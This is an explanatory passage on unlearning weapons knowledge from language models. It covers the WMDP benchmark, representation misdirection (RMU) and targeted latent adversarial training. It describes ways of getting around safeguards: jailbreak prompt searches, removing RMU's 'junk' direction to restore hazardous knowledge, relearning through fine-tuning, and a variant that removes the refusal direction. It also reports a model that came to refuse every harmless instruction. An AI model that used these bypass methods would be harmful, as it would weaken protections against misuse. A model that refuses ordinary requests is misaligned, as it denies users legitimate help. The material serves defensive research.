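# Targeted latent adversarial training with representation misdirection for unlearning weapons knowledge

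## What is weapons-knowledge unlearning for, and how is it measured?

Some of the text that large language models learn from would help someone make a virus more dangerous or break into a computer network. Unlearning means training a finished model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Researchers first used it for privacy, to delete particular records from a trained system. Weapons-knowledge unlearning applies this to whole areas of biology and cybersecurity.

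RMU-LAT is an unlearning method that combines representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, with targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), in which an adversary tries to restore the knowledge during training. Judging such a method requires knowing what unlearning should achieve that refusal does not, what the tests measure, and how much of the model an attacker can access.

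### Refusing and not knowing

The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. The model still holds the knowledge afterwards, and a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal, can expose it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed this in a small demonstration in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Yi-34B, an open model, declined one question about biology and one about cybersecurity, but answered both after an automated search found text to append to the prompts within about 50 steps.

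Unlearning tries to remove weapons knowledge from a model. If it succeeds, even a jailbroken model cannot provide useful help with weapons. Developers could instead filter hazardous text out of the training data, but users may restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model. A company that serves its model over the internet can run unlearning after any such fine-tuning and before the model answers anyone.

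*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly of gradient-based methods, distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts but may still hold it. In representation-level attenuation, training has weakened the internal traces of the material without removing them. In true forgetting, the model's outputs and internal workings are like those of a model that never saw the material. The survey found no method that achieves true forgetting. A model that only suppresses the material is closer to one that refuses to provide it than the word "unlearning" suggests.

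Even completely successful unlearning would remove much that defenders also need, such as a security engineer's knowledge of how break-ins work. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that providers give the unlearned model to the general public and the original to vetted users such as virologists and security professionals.

### What unlearning changes inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the vectors it receives. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and they depend on the input. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token. The model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes its vectors, and they stay the same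 from one prompt to the next.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less text, and it changes the weights. Most unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, which is a problem because anyone else who can fine-tune the model can train it in the opposite direction.

Shankar and colleagues explain that a model's knowledge is spread over many weights, and that the same weights are also used for unrelated knowledge. Developers therefore can't find a dangerous fact in the weights and delete it, so they use two sets of example texts. The forget set contains texts whose knowledge they want to remove, and the retain set contains texts on which the model should stay unchanged.

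For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, they took passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model screen them for relevance. They also compiled retain sets of ordinary biology and computing, but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets differed plainly in content. The drawback is that Wikitext does little to train the model to distinguish dangerous virology from textbook virology.

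A forget set for weapons knowledge is also only a sample, because nobody can list everything that might help build a weapon. This differs from deleting a customer's records, which can all be listed. Li and colleagues therefore withhold the test questions from the unlearning method, which has to generalise from a limited body of text to a whole field.

### The WMDP benchmark

Those test questions form the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #32*) and a consortium of academics and technical consultants. The work cost more than $200,000. Experts first drew up threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through, and then wrote four-choice questions about the knowledge each stage requires. At least two experts from different organisations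 checked every question.

The benchmark is a proxy because a public list of questions and answers on how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. Its questions instead cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, closely related to it, or a component of it. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible comes before the development of new ones. The assumption is that a model which loses this surrounding knowledge will lose the dangerous knowledge too. Domain experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and lawyers helped check the rest against United States export controls.

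Li and colleagues ran a limited test of whether results on the public questions carry over to more sensitive ones. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they privately tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on them. Its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning with RMU. This is encouraging, but the test covered one model, one method and one subject, and with 122 questions the margin of error is almost nine percentage points either way.

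The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, says the benchmark has 4,157 questions, but the version that Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 has 3,668. Some copies of the paper give the older total in places, but the subject counts in those copies add up to 3,668. The table shows these counts and the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly before any unlearning, as measured by Li and colleagues.

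| | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,273 | 1,987 | 408 |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 |

All four models date from 2023, so the figures are a starting point for the unlearning experiments and no guide to present-day AI.

Each question has four choices, so random guessing scores 25% on average, and an unlearning method aims to lower the model's score to that level. A random guesser would score within about 2.4 percentage points of 25% on WMDP-Bio 95% of the time, and within about 1.9 points on WMDP-Cyber. The test counts the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gives the highest score as its answer, so the model doesn't write a response and can't decline. A model that would refuse the same question in conversation can therefore still do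 well.

Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity knowledge but not chemistry. They considered WMDP-Chem useful for measuring hazard, but were unsure whether the benefit of removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They also had doubts about cybersecurity, where most knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. They thought biology was the best case for unlearning because some biology knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is mainly useful to attackers.

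### What a WMDP score can show

A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about the groundwork for a weapon probably lacks the knowledge to help build one. A high score does not show that a model could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps, or may have memorised them without understanding. Memorisation is a particular worry for WMDP-Bio because many of its questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly also does not show that the model would give a user timely help during a project.

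One could also object that knowledge is the wrong thing to measure, since the hard part of making a bioweapon is getting the materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen those constraints, and that some knowledge, such as where DNA-order screening has gaps, helps a person get around them. This is a reasonable argument for measuring knowledge, but it gives no way to convert ten points of WMDP accuracy into an amount of danger.

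Unlearning also makes a low score harder to interpret. In an ordinary model, a score near 25% suggests that the model never had the knowledge. After unlearning, the same score could come from a model that has lost the knowledge, one that still has it but no longer uses it to answer the question, or one too damaged to handle the question at all. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". Tests of general ability help to rule out damage, and attacks probe for remaining knowledge.

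### Checking for side effects

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, like WMDP, and covers 57 subjects, from law to college biology. AGIEval draws its questions from exams written for people, such as university entrance and law school admission tests. In MT-Bench, the model holds a short multi-turn conversation, and a second model rates its replies from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as the second model in their experiments.

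The two formats can give very different results. When Li and colleagues applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method designed for image classifiers, to Zephyr-7B, the model's accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell modestly, from 58.1% to 51.2%. Its MT-Bench rating, which measures the quality of its conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43, too low for a useful assistant.

An overall MMLU score can also obscure damage to a single subject. Virology is one of 57 subjects, so a model could lose all of it and the score would barely change. Li and colleagues therefore also report separate results for virology, computer security, college biology and college computer science, the subjects that careless unlearning would harm most.

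### What an attacker can reach

An unlearned model may hold up against one attacker and fail against another with better access. There are three levels to keep apart.

An attacker with prompt access sends text to a model hosted by someone else and reads the output, sometimes with scores for individual tokens. Li and colleagues had this situation in mind for WMDP. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model remotely, but the provider keeps control of the model and can run unlearning again before deploying the fine-tuned version.

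An attacker with access to activations can read or change the vectors inside the model as it runs. An embedding-space attack changes the vectors that represent the input tokens, so it is not limited to real words. Other attacks target later layers. Providers do not normally expose these vectors, so a person who can change them usually has a copy of the model.

An attacker with access to the weights can do all of this and can also edit the weights or fine-tune the model on new text. Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after further fine-tuning. A tampering attack is any attack that changes activations or weights rather than only the prompt. Shankar and colleagues instead divide attackers into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box attackers can only prompt the model, grey-box attackers also know facts about it, such as its architecture or the unlearning procedure, and white-box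 attackers have full access.

Anyone can have the third kind of access to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for download. The developer cannot monitor what happens to the copies, add a filter later or take the model back, so the model's protection must survive in the weights themselves. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not provide this, because RMU failed to stop relearning in their own fine-tuning test. They added that the risk would remain unaddressed if open models caught up with closed ones. Open models have since largely caught up. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026.

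### Recovered share

Attack results are hard to compare when the models began at different scores. The recovered share puts them on one scale. It is the part of the accuracy lost in unlearning that an attack restores:

recovered share = (accuracy after attack − unlearned accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 65% on WMDP-Bio. Unlearning lowers its score to 30%, a loss of 35 points, and an attack then raises it to 51%. The attack has regained 21 of the 35 points, so the recovered share is 60%. The share is 0% if an attack leaves the score unchanged and 100% if it restores the original accuracy. Fine-tuning can push the share above 100% because it can add knowledge the original model lacked.

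Guessing does not distort the figure, which is a ratio of two accuracy differences. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*) = 0.25 + 0.75*k*. The difference between two expected accuracies is therefore 0.75 times the difference in *k*, and the 0.75 cancels when one difference is divided by the other.

The recovered share is less reliable when unlearning lowers accuracy only slightly. Zephyr-7B starts at 44.0% on WMDP-Cyber, so even perfect unlearning can lower its score by only 19 points, compared with almost 39 on WMDP-Bio. A random change of two points in the score after an attack therefore shifts the recovered share by more than ten percentage points on the cybersecurity questions and by about five on the biology questions.

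A low recovered share can also make a weak method look better than it is. Suppose a second method lowers the invented model's accuracy only to 45%, and an attack again raises it to 51%. The recovered share is 6/20, or 30%, which is half the earlier figure, but the attacker still gets an equally accurate model. The recovered share should therefore be reported together with the accuracy after the attack.

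## How does representation misdirection suppress hazardous knowledge?

RMU trains a model to produce activations on hazardous text that its later layers cannot use, while keeping its usual activations on everything else. As a result, the model's answers on hazardous topics become much worse. Li and colleagues introduced the method together with the WMDP benchmark.

### The two losses

Training updates one copy of the model and keeps a second copy frozen to supply reference activations. The developer picks a layer, ℓ, and creates a random vector *u* by drawing each entry between 0 and 1, then scaling the vector to length 1. The target is *c·u*, where *c* is a fixed number. For a given subject, the target is the same for every token of the forget set throughout training.

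Write *h(t)* for the updated model's activation at layer ℓ on a token *t*, and *h₀(t)* for the frozen model's activation on the same token. The forget loss is the average squared distance to the target, and the retain loss is the average squared distance to the frozen model:

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖*h(t)* − *c·u*‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖*h(t)* − *h₀(t)*‖²

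total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The weight *α* controls how strongly training preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text. To remove hazardous knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, training alternates between the two forget sets.

RMU changes only a few of the model's weights. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. RMU updates the MLPs of layer ℓ and the two layers before it, because Li and colleagues think a model encodes knowledge in its MLPs. Neither loss depends on anything after layer ℓ, which saves enough memory to make the method practical on a model with 34 billion weights. RMU therefore also leaves every later layer unchanged, along with any knowledge stored there.

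In a two-dimensional example, let *u* be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let *c* be 10, so the target is (6, 8). Suppose a hazardous token has the activation (1, 0). Its squared distance from the target is (6 − 1)² + (8 − 0)² = 25 + 64 = 89. The gradient of this loss with respect to the activation is twice the difference, (−10, −16), and training moves the activation in the opposite direction. A step of one tenth of the gradient takes the activation to (2, 1.6) and cuts the squared distance to 16 + 40.96 = 56.96. The activation's length has grown from 1 to about 2.6, and it approaches 10 as the steps continue.

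A second hazardous token's activation starts at (0, 1), and the same kind of step moves it to (1.2, 2.4). The distance between the two activations falls from 1.41 to 1.13. If both reached (6, 8), the vectors would be identical, and the later layers could not use them to distinguish the two tokens.

In real training, a step changes weights, so a change made for one token also affects others. Suppose the step above also moves a token from a Wikipedia article from (−1, 1) to (−0.9, 1.2). Its squared distance from the frozen activation is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If *α* is 100 (an invented value), this adds 5 to the total loss, while the forget loss drops by 32. The step still lowers the total loss by 27, but a step with the same effect on the forget loss that left the Wikipedia token alone would lower it by 32. Over many steps, training therefore favours weight changes that respond to features found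 in hazardous text but not in Wikipedia.

### From a chosen direction to a random one

The first release of the WMDP paper described a different method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT took the model's activations on a prompt that cast it as a novice in some topic and subtracted its activations on a prompt that cast it as an expert, which gave a direction *v*. It then trained the activation on each hazardous token towards *h₀(t)* + *c·v*, the original activation shifted towards the novice. This was meant to leave the model with a beginner's knowledge of the topic.

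Further experiments convinced Li and colleagues that this idea did not explain the results. CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and the direction was unimportant. They replaced the novice direction with a random vector that gave a target of the same length, and performance held up. They published this simpler method as RMU. All the scores below are for RMU and come from the conference version of their paper. They can't be compared with the scores for CUT, which came from an earlier set of questions.

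RMU also changed the formula by sending all forget-set activations to one point. CUT shifts each activation from where it started, so two tokens that receive the same push stay as far apart as before. A later experiment suggests that a large shift is enough to remove the knowledge, even without collapsing the activations to one point. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) shifted forget-set activations by a fixed random vector, and Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber fell from 54.4% to 25.6%.

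The vector has to stay fixed. When the same researchers drew a new one at every training step, accuracy ended at 53.1%, compared with 26.5% for a fixed vector in the same test. Random pushes in all directions cancel out, so the original activation has the smallest average squared distance to the targets. RMU's own vectors have no negative entries, so new draws would not cancel completely, and resampling might do less harm with RMU.

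### The first results

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for two models. Apart from the MT-Bench ratings, the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Zephyr-7B, original | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Yi-34B, original | Yi-34B, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
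| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 7.65 | 7.59 |

RMU removed between 83% and 89% of each model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. All four WMDP scores remain a few points higher than guessing would plausibly produce. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse. None of them brought WMDP-Bio below 43.8% or WMDP-Cyber below 35.0%, and each lowered the MMLU score by at least 6.9 points, compared with one point for RMU. RMU left Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Chem score at 45.8%, which is desirable because the forget sets contained no chemistry.

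RMU greatly reduced accuracy in the subjects closest to its target. Virology fell to chance in both models, and computer security fell by 20 points in Zephyr-7B and 38 in Yi-34B. These tests are small, with 166 and 100 questions, but the drops are much too large to be noise. MMLU's questions are introductory, so RMU removed textbook knowledge that a nursing student or a network administrator would want. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to using Wikitext as the retain set, and they encouraged others to try their unused biology and computing sets.

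### Probes and a prompt search

Li and colleagues gave two reasons to think that RMU had done more than hide the knowledge. One was a test with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations, in this case which of the four answers is correct. The researchers trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance.

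This rules out the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model computes the right answer internally but does not output it. It is weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because a probe reads only the model's activations, which RMU has already disrupted. If the later layers could still supply a fact when given normal activations, a probe on the disrupted ones would miss it.

An automated prompt search got past the original Yi-34B's refusals within about 50 steps. The same search ran against the RMU version for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end graphics processor, and the model still produced gibberish.

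The test used one search algorithm on one model and covered two of the 3,260 questions in the two benchmarks, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues call it "qualitative". The failure may also reflect a weakness of the search, which relies on gradients that RMU makes uninformative. The experiment did not test attackers who can fine-tune the model, whom RMU failed to stop.

### Why the model produces gibberish

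Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so whatever an early layer adds is still present at later layers. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous prompts before and after RMU. The activations diverged sharply at the output of the seventh layer, the layer Li and colleagues had chosen for the loss, and the unlearned model's vectors became much longer there. They describe RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing almost nothing.

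The length of the junk matters because models of this type rescale the running vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP block. Suppose the useful part of the vector has length 1 and the junk has length 10, at right angles to it. After rescaling, the block receives the useful part at about a tenth of its usual strength, mixed with a large signal that never occurred in its original training. Junk in almost any direction would have this effect, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that length was what mattered.

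Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what happens at the output. They assume that RMU has succeeded, so that the activation on every hazardous token is *c·u* + *ε*, where *ε* is a small random error. Let *g* stand for all the later layers together, and *W* for the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g* at *c·u*, then approximately

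scores = *W g(c·u)* + *W J ε*

The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt, so the prompt can affect the scores only through *ε*, which is small and carries little information about the question. The model must still output a next token, so it produces text unrelated to the question. In one of Arditi and Chughtai's examples, the unlearned model wrote "The" followed by many blank lines.

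Dang and colleagues checked part of this account by having Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 questions and recording the highest next-token score each time. After RMU, these scores were lower and varied less than in the original model. The lower scores fit their prediction that the model would become less confident, and the smaller variation would be expected if every hazardous prompt led to nearly the same internal state.

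A larger *c* lowers WMDP accuracy faster but damages MMLU more. The analysis also shows why the choice of layer matters. When Dang and colleagues held *c* constant and varied the layer, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B and was ineffective from layer 11 onwards. Activations grow longer as they pass through the model, and in the later layers they were already longer than the target, so training failed to move them. The researchers' variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a fixed multiple of the original activation's length and works at most layers. At layer 7 it lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% in their own run of RMU, but MMLU was 1.8 points lower.

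To test whether the knowledge was gone, Arditi and Chughtai estimated the junk direction and removed it from the activations of the unlearned Zephyr-7B. This requires access to the model's activations or weights, and they also used the original model to find the direction. The unlearned model became mostly coherent again. It regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Bio and 45% on WMDP-Cyber, which on Li and colleagues' scores would mean accuracies of roughly 54% and 35%.

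That result undercuts the probe test. Probes had found almost nothing in the activations of RMU models, yet much of the lost accuracy returned once the junk was removed. Most of the suppression in biology therefore seems to have come from interference with knowledge that was still in the weights. However, the experiment was a few days' informal work on a single model, and the repaired model sometimes wrote fluent but wrong answers. Arditi and Chughtai suggest this is because RMU redirected neurons that used to contribute to hazardous answers, so they now write junk instead of making their old contribution. Their first attempts to check this were inconclusive.

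### Side effects on harmless questions

If RMU teaches a model to inject junk when it detects hazardous text, the model may also mistakenly do so on harmless text. In the position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that small, benign changes to standard tests revealed much more damage to retained knowledge than the original tests did. The results were most sensitive to changes that linked material to forget with material to retain, even loosely.

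Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested how much a forget-set term in an ordinary question lowers a model's accuracy after RMU. They replaced one of the wrong answers in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. Zephyr-7B's accuracy after RMU was 19.0% lower than the original model's. Methods that train a model to treat forget-set text as a bad answer reduced accuracy by 27.8% to 58.4%.

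The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that training ties to a trigger. The trigger here is a term from the forget set and the response is the junk vector, though the link is unintended. On this view, the strength of the unlearning and the side effect have a common source, and in their tests accuracy on the altered questions did fall as *c* rose. Early layers need a smaller *c*, so choosing one of them limits the damage.

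One remedy is to add a little random noise to the frozen model's activations on retain-set text, so that the updated model becomes less sensitive to small disturbances. For RMU, this recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy, while WMDP and ordinary MMLU scores stayed about the same. For Adaptive RMU, it recovered 81.7%. Too much noise made the results worse again. The accompanying theory is only modestly reassuring, because in its formula the probability that the noise cancels a trigger's effect never exceeds one half.

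In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues replaced the random target vector with a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. Pushing forget-set activations along one of these directions still lowered WMDP accuracy, but it also changed the model's behaviour on text unrelated to weapons. Llama-3-8B originally refused 3.8% of a set of harmless instructions. After unlearning with a refusal direction, it refused all of them, although its MMLU score dropped by only 1.3 points. With a truthfulness direction, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 39.0% to 44.9%.

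These shifts are possible because the retain loss holds activations in place only on retain-set text. An instruction to write a recipe resembles neither a Wikipedia article nor a virology paper, so neither the retain loss nor the forget loss directly determines how the model processes it. A developer could use this freedom to make an unlearned model decline politely where RMU would produce gibberish, but someone else could use it to weaken a safeguard. A variant that removes the refusal direction from forget-set activations cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%, while also lowering its WMDP score, as unlearning is meant to do.

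A random vector is a safer choice, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is very likely to be nearly perpendicular to any particular concept. In most of the tests, it changed the models' other behaviour only slightly. But when Dang and colleagues unlearned Mistral-7B with a random vector and asked it to label positive film reviews, the model answered neither "positive" nor "negative" in 93.2% of cases. The original model labelled every review, 89.8% of them correctly.

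## How is targeted latent adversarial training added to RMU?

RMU trains a model on unaltered hazardous text and does not account for later interference with the model's activations. RMU-LAT adds this interference during training. An optimisation procedure, called the adversary, alters the activations on each hazardous text to bring the knowledge back, and the model learns to suppress the text despite the alteration. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the combination in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, where they also used targeted LAT against jailbreaks and backdoors.

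### Adversarial training

The underlying technique comes from image recognition. An attacker can often change a picture too slightly for anyone to notice and still make a classifier mislabel it. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training example, and the model learns to give the right answer on the altered version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

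min over *θ* of the average over examples (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *δ* is the attacker's change, chosen from the set *S* of allowed changes. The loss *L* is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training that defends against it.

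Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on an image but 3.0 after the worst allowed change, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training favours the first model because it has the lower loss on the unaltered image, but adversarial training favours the second because it has the lower loss after the change.

The formula also guarantees that if the loss on an example is small even for the worst change in *S*, no change in *S* can fool the model on that example. This holds only if the attack used in training finds something close to the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues started their attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so a better attack of the same kind probably did not exist. Their network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, and their network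 for small colour photographs kept 46%.

### Moving the attack from inputs to activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a model's activations instead of its prompt, because an optimiser can adjust activations smoothly. Attacks on text have to swap whole tokens, since a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. This makes the search slow, and there are far too many possible prompts to cover.

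*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) illustrates the method's appeal with a hypothetical model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a very hard cryptographic problem. Nobody searching through prompts would find that solution. But the solution must trigger the misbehavior by changing the model's activations, and an adversary with access to those activations could make the same change directly.

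To write LAT as a formula, split the model into two parts. The function *f* computes the activations at a chosen layer, and *g* turns them into the output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this objective:

min over *θ* of the sum over *i* of [ max over *δᵢ* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ*) + *δᵢ*), *yᵢ*) ], with ‖*δᵢ*‖ ≤ *ε*

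The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that the adversary adds *δᵢ* after *f* instead of before it. The perturbation budget *ε* is the maximum allowed length of *δᵢ*.

Casper and colleagues trained with the perturbations so that models would withstand prompts and other inputs that the developers had not foreseen. They were not trying to stop attackers who can edit activations. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, compares the approach to building codes, under which engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load.

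Their results were promising but uneven. In image classification, LAT gave clearly better trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness than training against attacks on the input. In text classification, the advantage was about 1%. When they tried to remove planted backdoors from Llama-2-7B, LAT did better with one fine-tuning dataset and worse with another for the same backdoors. Some settings strengthened a backdoor.

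### Giving the adversary a target

The adversary in that objective is untargeted. It raises the loss on good behaviour, and any failure will do. A developer who already knows which failure to prevent can use a targeted adversary, which lowers the loss on a chosen bad output, *ỹᵢ*. Both work within the budget:

untargeted adversary: max over *δᵢ* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ*) + *δᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

targeted adversary: min over *δᵢ* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ*) + *δᵢ*), *ỹᵢ*)

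Suppose an adversary can choose between two perturbations to a model that should refuse a harmful request. Under perturbation A, the model refuses with probability 0.2, complies with probability 0.1 and writes gibberish with probability 0.7. Under perturbation B, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05. An untargeted adversary picks A because it makes refusal less likely, and the model then mostly learns not to write gibberish. A targeted adversary picks B because it makes compliance more likely, so the model is trained to resist complying, which is the failure that matters.

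This distinction matters even more for unlearning than for refusal, because gibberish on hazardous text is an acceptable result for RMU. Sheshadri and colleagues use the forget-set text itself as the bad output, so the adversary tries to make the model predict that text well, as the original model could.

They compared the two kinds of adversary when training Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The untargeted version did less damage to general abilities and was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks. It did much worse against an automated prompt search and against an attack that writes the beginning of the model's reply. This supports using a target in RMU only indirectly, because the experiment was about refusals.

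### Finding a perturbation within the budget

The adversary uses projected gradient descent to build up *δ* in small steps. At each step, it computes how its loss would change with each entry of *δ* and moves *δ* in the direction that lowers the loss. If *δ* is then longer than *ε*, the projection shrinks it to length *ε* without changing its direction.

With a budget of 1, for example, a step might take *δ* to (0.9, −1.2). This vector has length √(0.81 + 1.44) = 1.5, so the projection divides it by 1.5 to give (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The next step starts from there.

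Training cannot improve the model unless the adversary's changes are limited. Jermyn gives the example of a model trained never to output a particular word. An adversary that can change the last layer without limit can always force the word out, whatever the model has learned. Jermyn therefore proposed limiting the size of the changes, the number of activations they affect, and how close they come to the output.

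A tight budget causes the opposite problem. A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that if bad behaviour depends on one activation becoming very large, an adversary restricted to small changes may never trigger it, so training would not remove that behaviour.

### The RMU-LAT loop

Sheshadri and colleagues keep RMU's forget and retain losses and add the adversary only on forget-set text. One round of training goes as follows:

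1. Take a passage from the forget set and run it through the current model.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, within the budget and just before the RMU layer, that makes the model predict the passage well.
3. Hold the perturbation fixed and compute RMU's forget loss with it in place.
4. Compute the retain loss on ordinary text, without any perturbation.
5. Update the weights to lower the combined loss, then start again with new text and a new perturbation.

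The adversary's loss is the usual next-token loss on the passage. If *tⱼ* is the passage's *j*th token, then

adversary's loss = − sum over *j* of log *P*(*tⱼ* | *g*(*f*(tokens before *tⱼ*) + *δ*))

The model's loss is RMU's, with *δ* added to the forget term:

model's loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖*h(t)* + *δ* − *c·u*‖² + *α* × average over retain-set tokens of ‖*h(t)* − *h₀(t)*‖²

In the two-dimensional example of RMU, a hazardous token had the activation (1, 0) and the target was (6, 8), so the squared distance was 89. Suppose the adversary has a budget of 1 and finds that adding (0, −1) does the most to restore the hazardous text. The perturbed activation is (1, −1), and its squared distance from the target is 25 + 81 = 106. Training must now move this perturbed activation to the target too.

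The gradient is (−10, −18), compared with (−10, −16) in plain RMU. Subtracting one tenth of it moves the unperturbed activation to (2, 1.8) instead of (2, 1.6), so the model moves further in the direction opposite to the attack. With the perturbation, the activation is (2, 0.8), and its squared distance to the target has fallen from 106 to 67.84. If the adversary always used (0, −1), the unperturbed activation would end up at (6, 9), overshooting the target by the amount the perturbation subtracts.

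### Where the perturbation enters

The loss formula in Sheshadri and colleagues' appendix, which the example follows, adds *δ* to the output of the RMU layer, but they say their experiments added it just before that layer. This matters because a layer can learn to respond less to a perturbation only if the perturbation passes through it.

Imagine that the perturbations on a token vary from round to round and average out to zero. If the adversary adds them to the layer's output, the average forget loss for that token is

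‖*h(t)* − *c·u*‖² + average of ‖*δ*‖²

Once the perturbations are fixed, the weights have no influence on the second term. Training would therefore lead to the same place as plain RMU. Now let the perturbation enter before the layer, and reduce the layer to a single number for simplicity: it multiplies its input *x* by *a* and adds *b*, and the target is *T*. The average loss becomes

(*ax* + *b* − *T*)² + *a*² × average of *δ*²

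This time training can lower the second term by making *a* smaller. If *δ* is 1 or −1, the term is 4 when *a* is 2 and 0.25 when *a* is 0.5. A smaller *a* means the layer passes on less of any change in its input. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and the adversary chooses directions that help restore the text, so training should reduce the layer's sensitivity in those directions.

The earlier position also gives the adversary a more realistic chance. Once RMU has moved an activation to (6, 8), a perturbation of length 1 cannot bring it back to (1, 0), more than nine units away. A small change before the layer might instead stop the layer from detecting that the text is hazardous, so that it never adds the junk. This fits Arditi and Chughtai's finding that the activations of an RMU model diverge sharply at the output of the RMU layer. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this position because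 it gave the greatest benefit of the layer combinations they tested.

### Two players with different objectives

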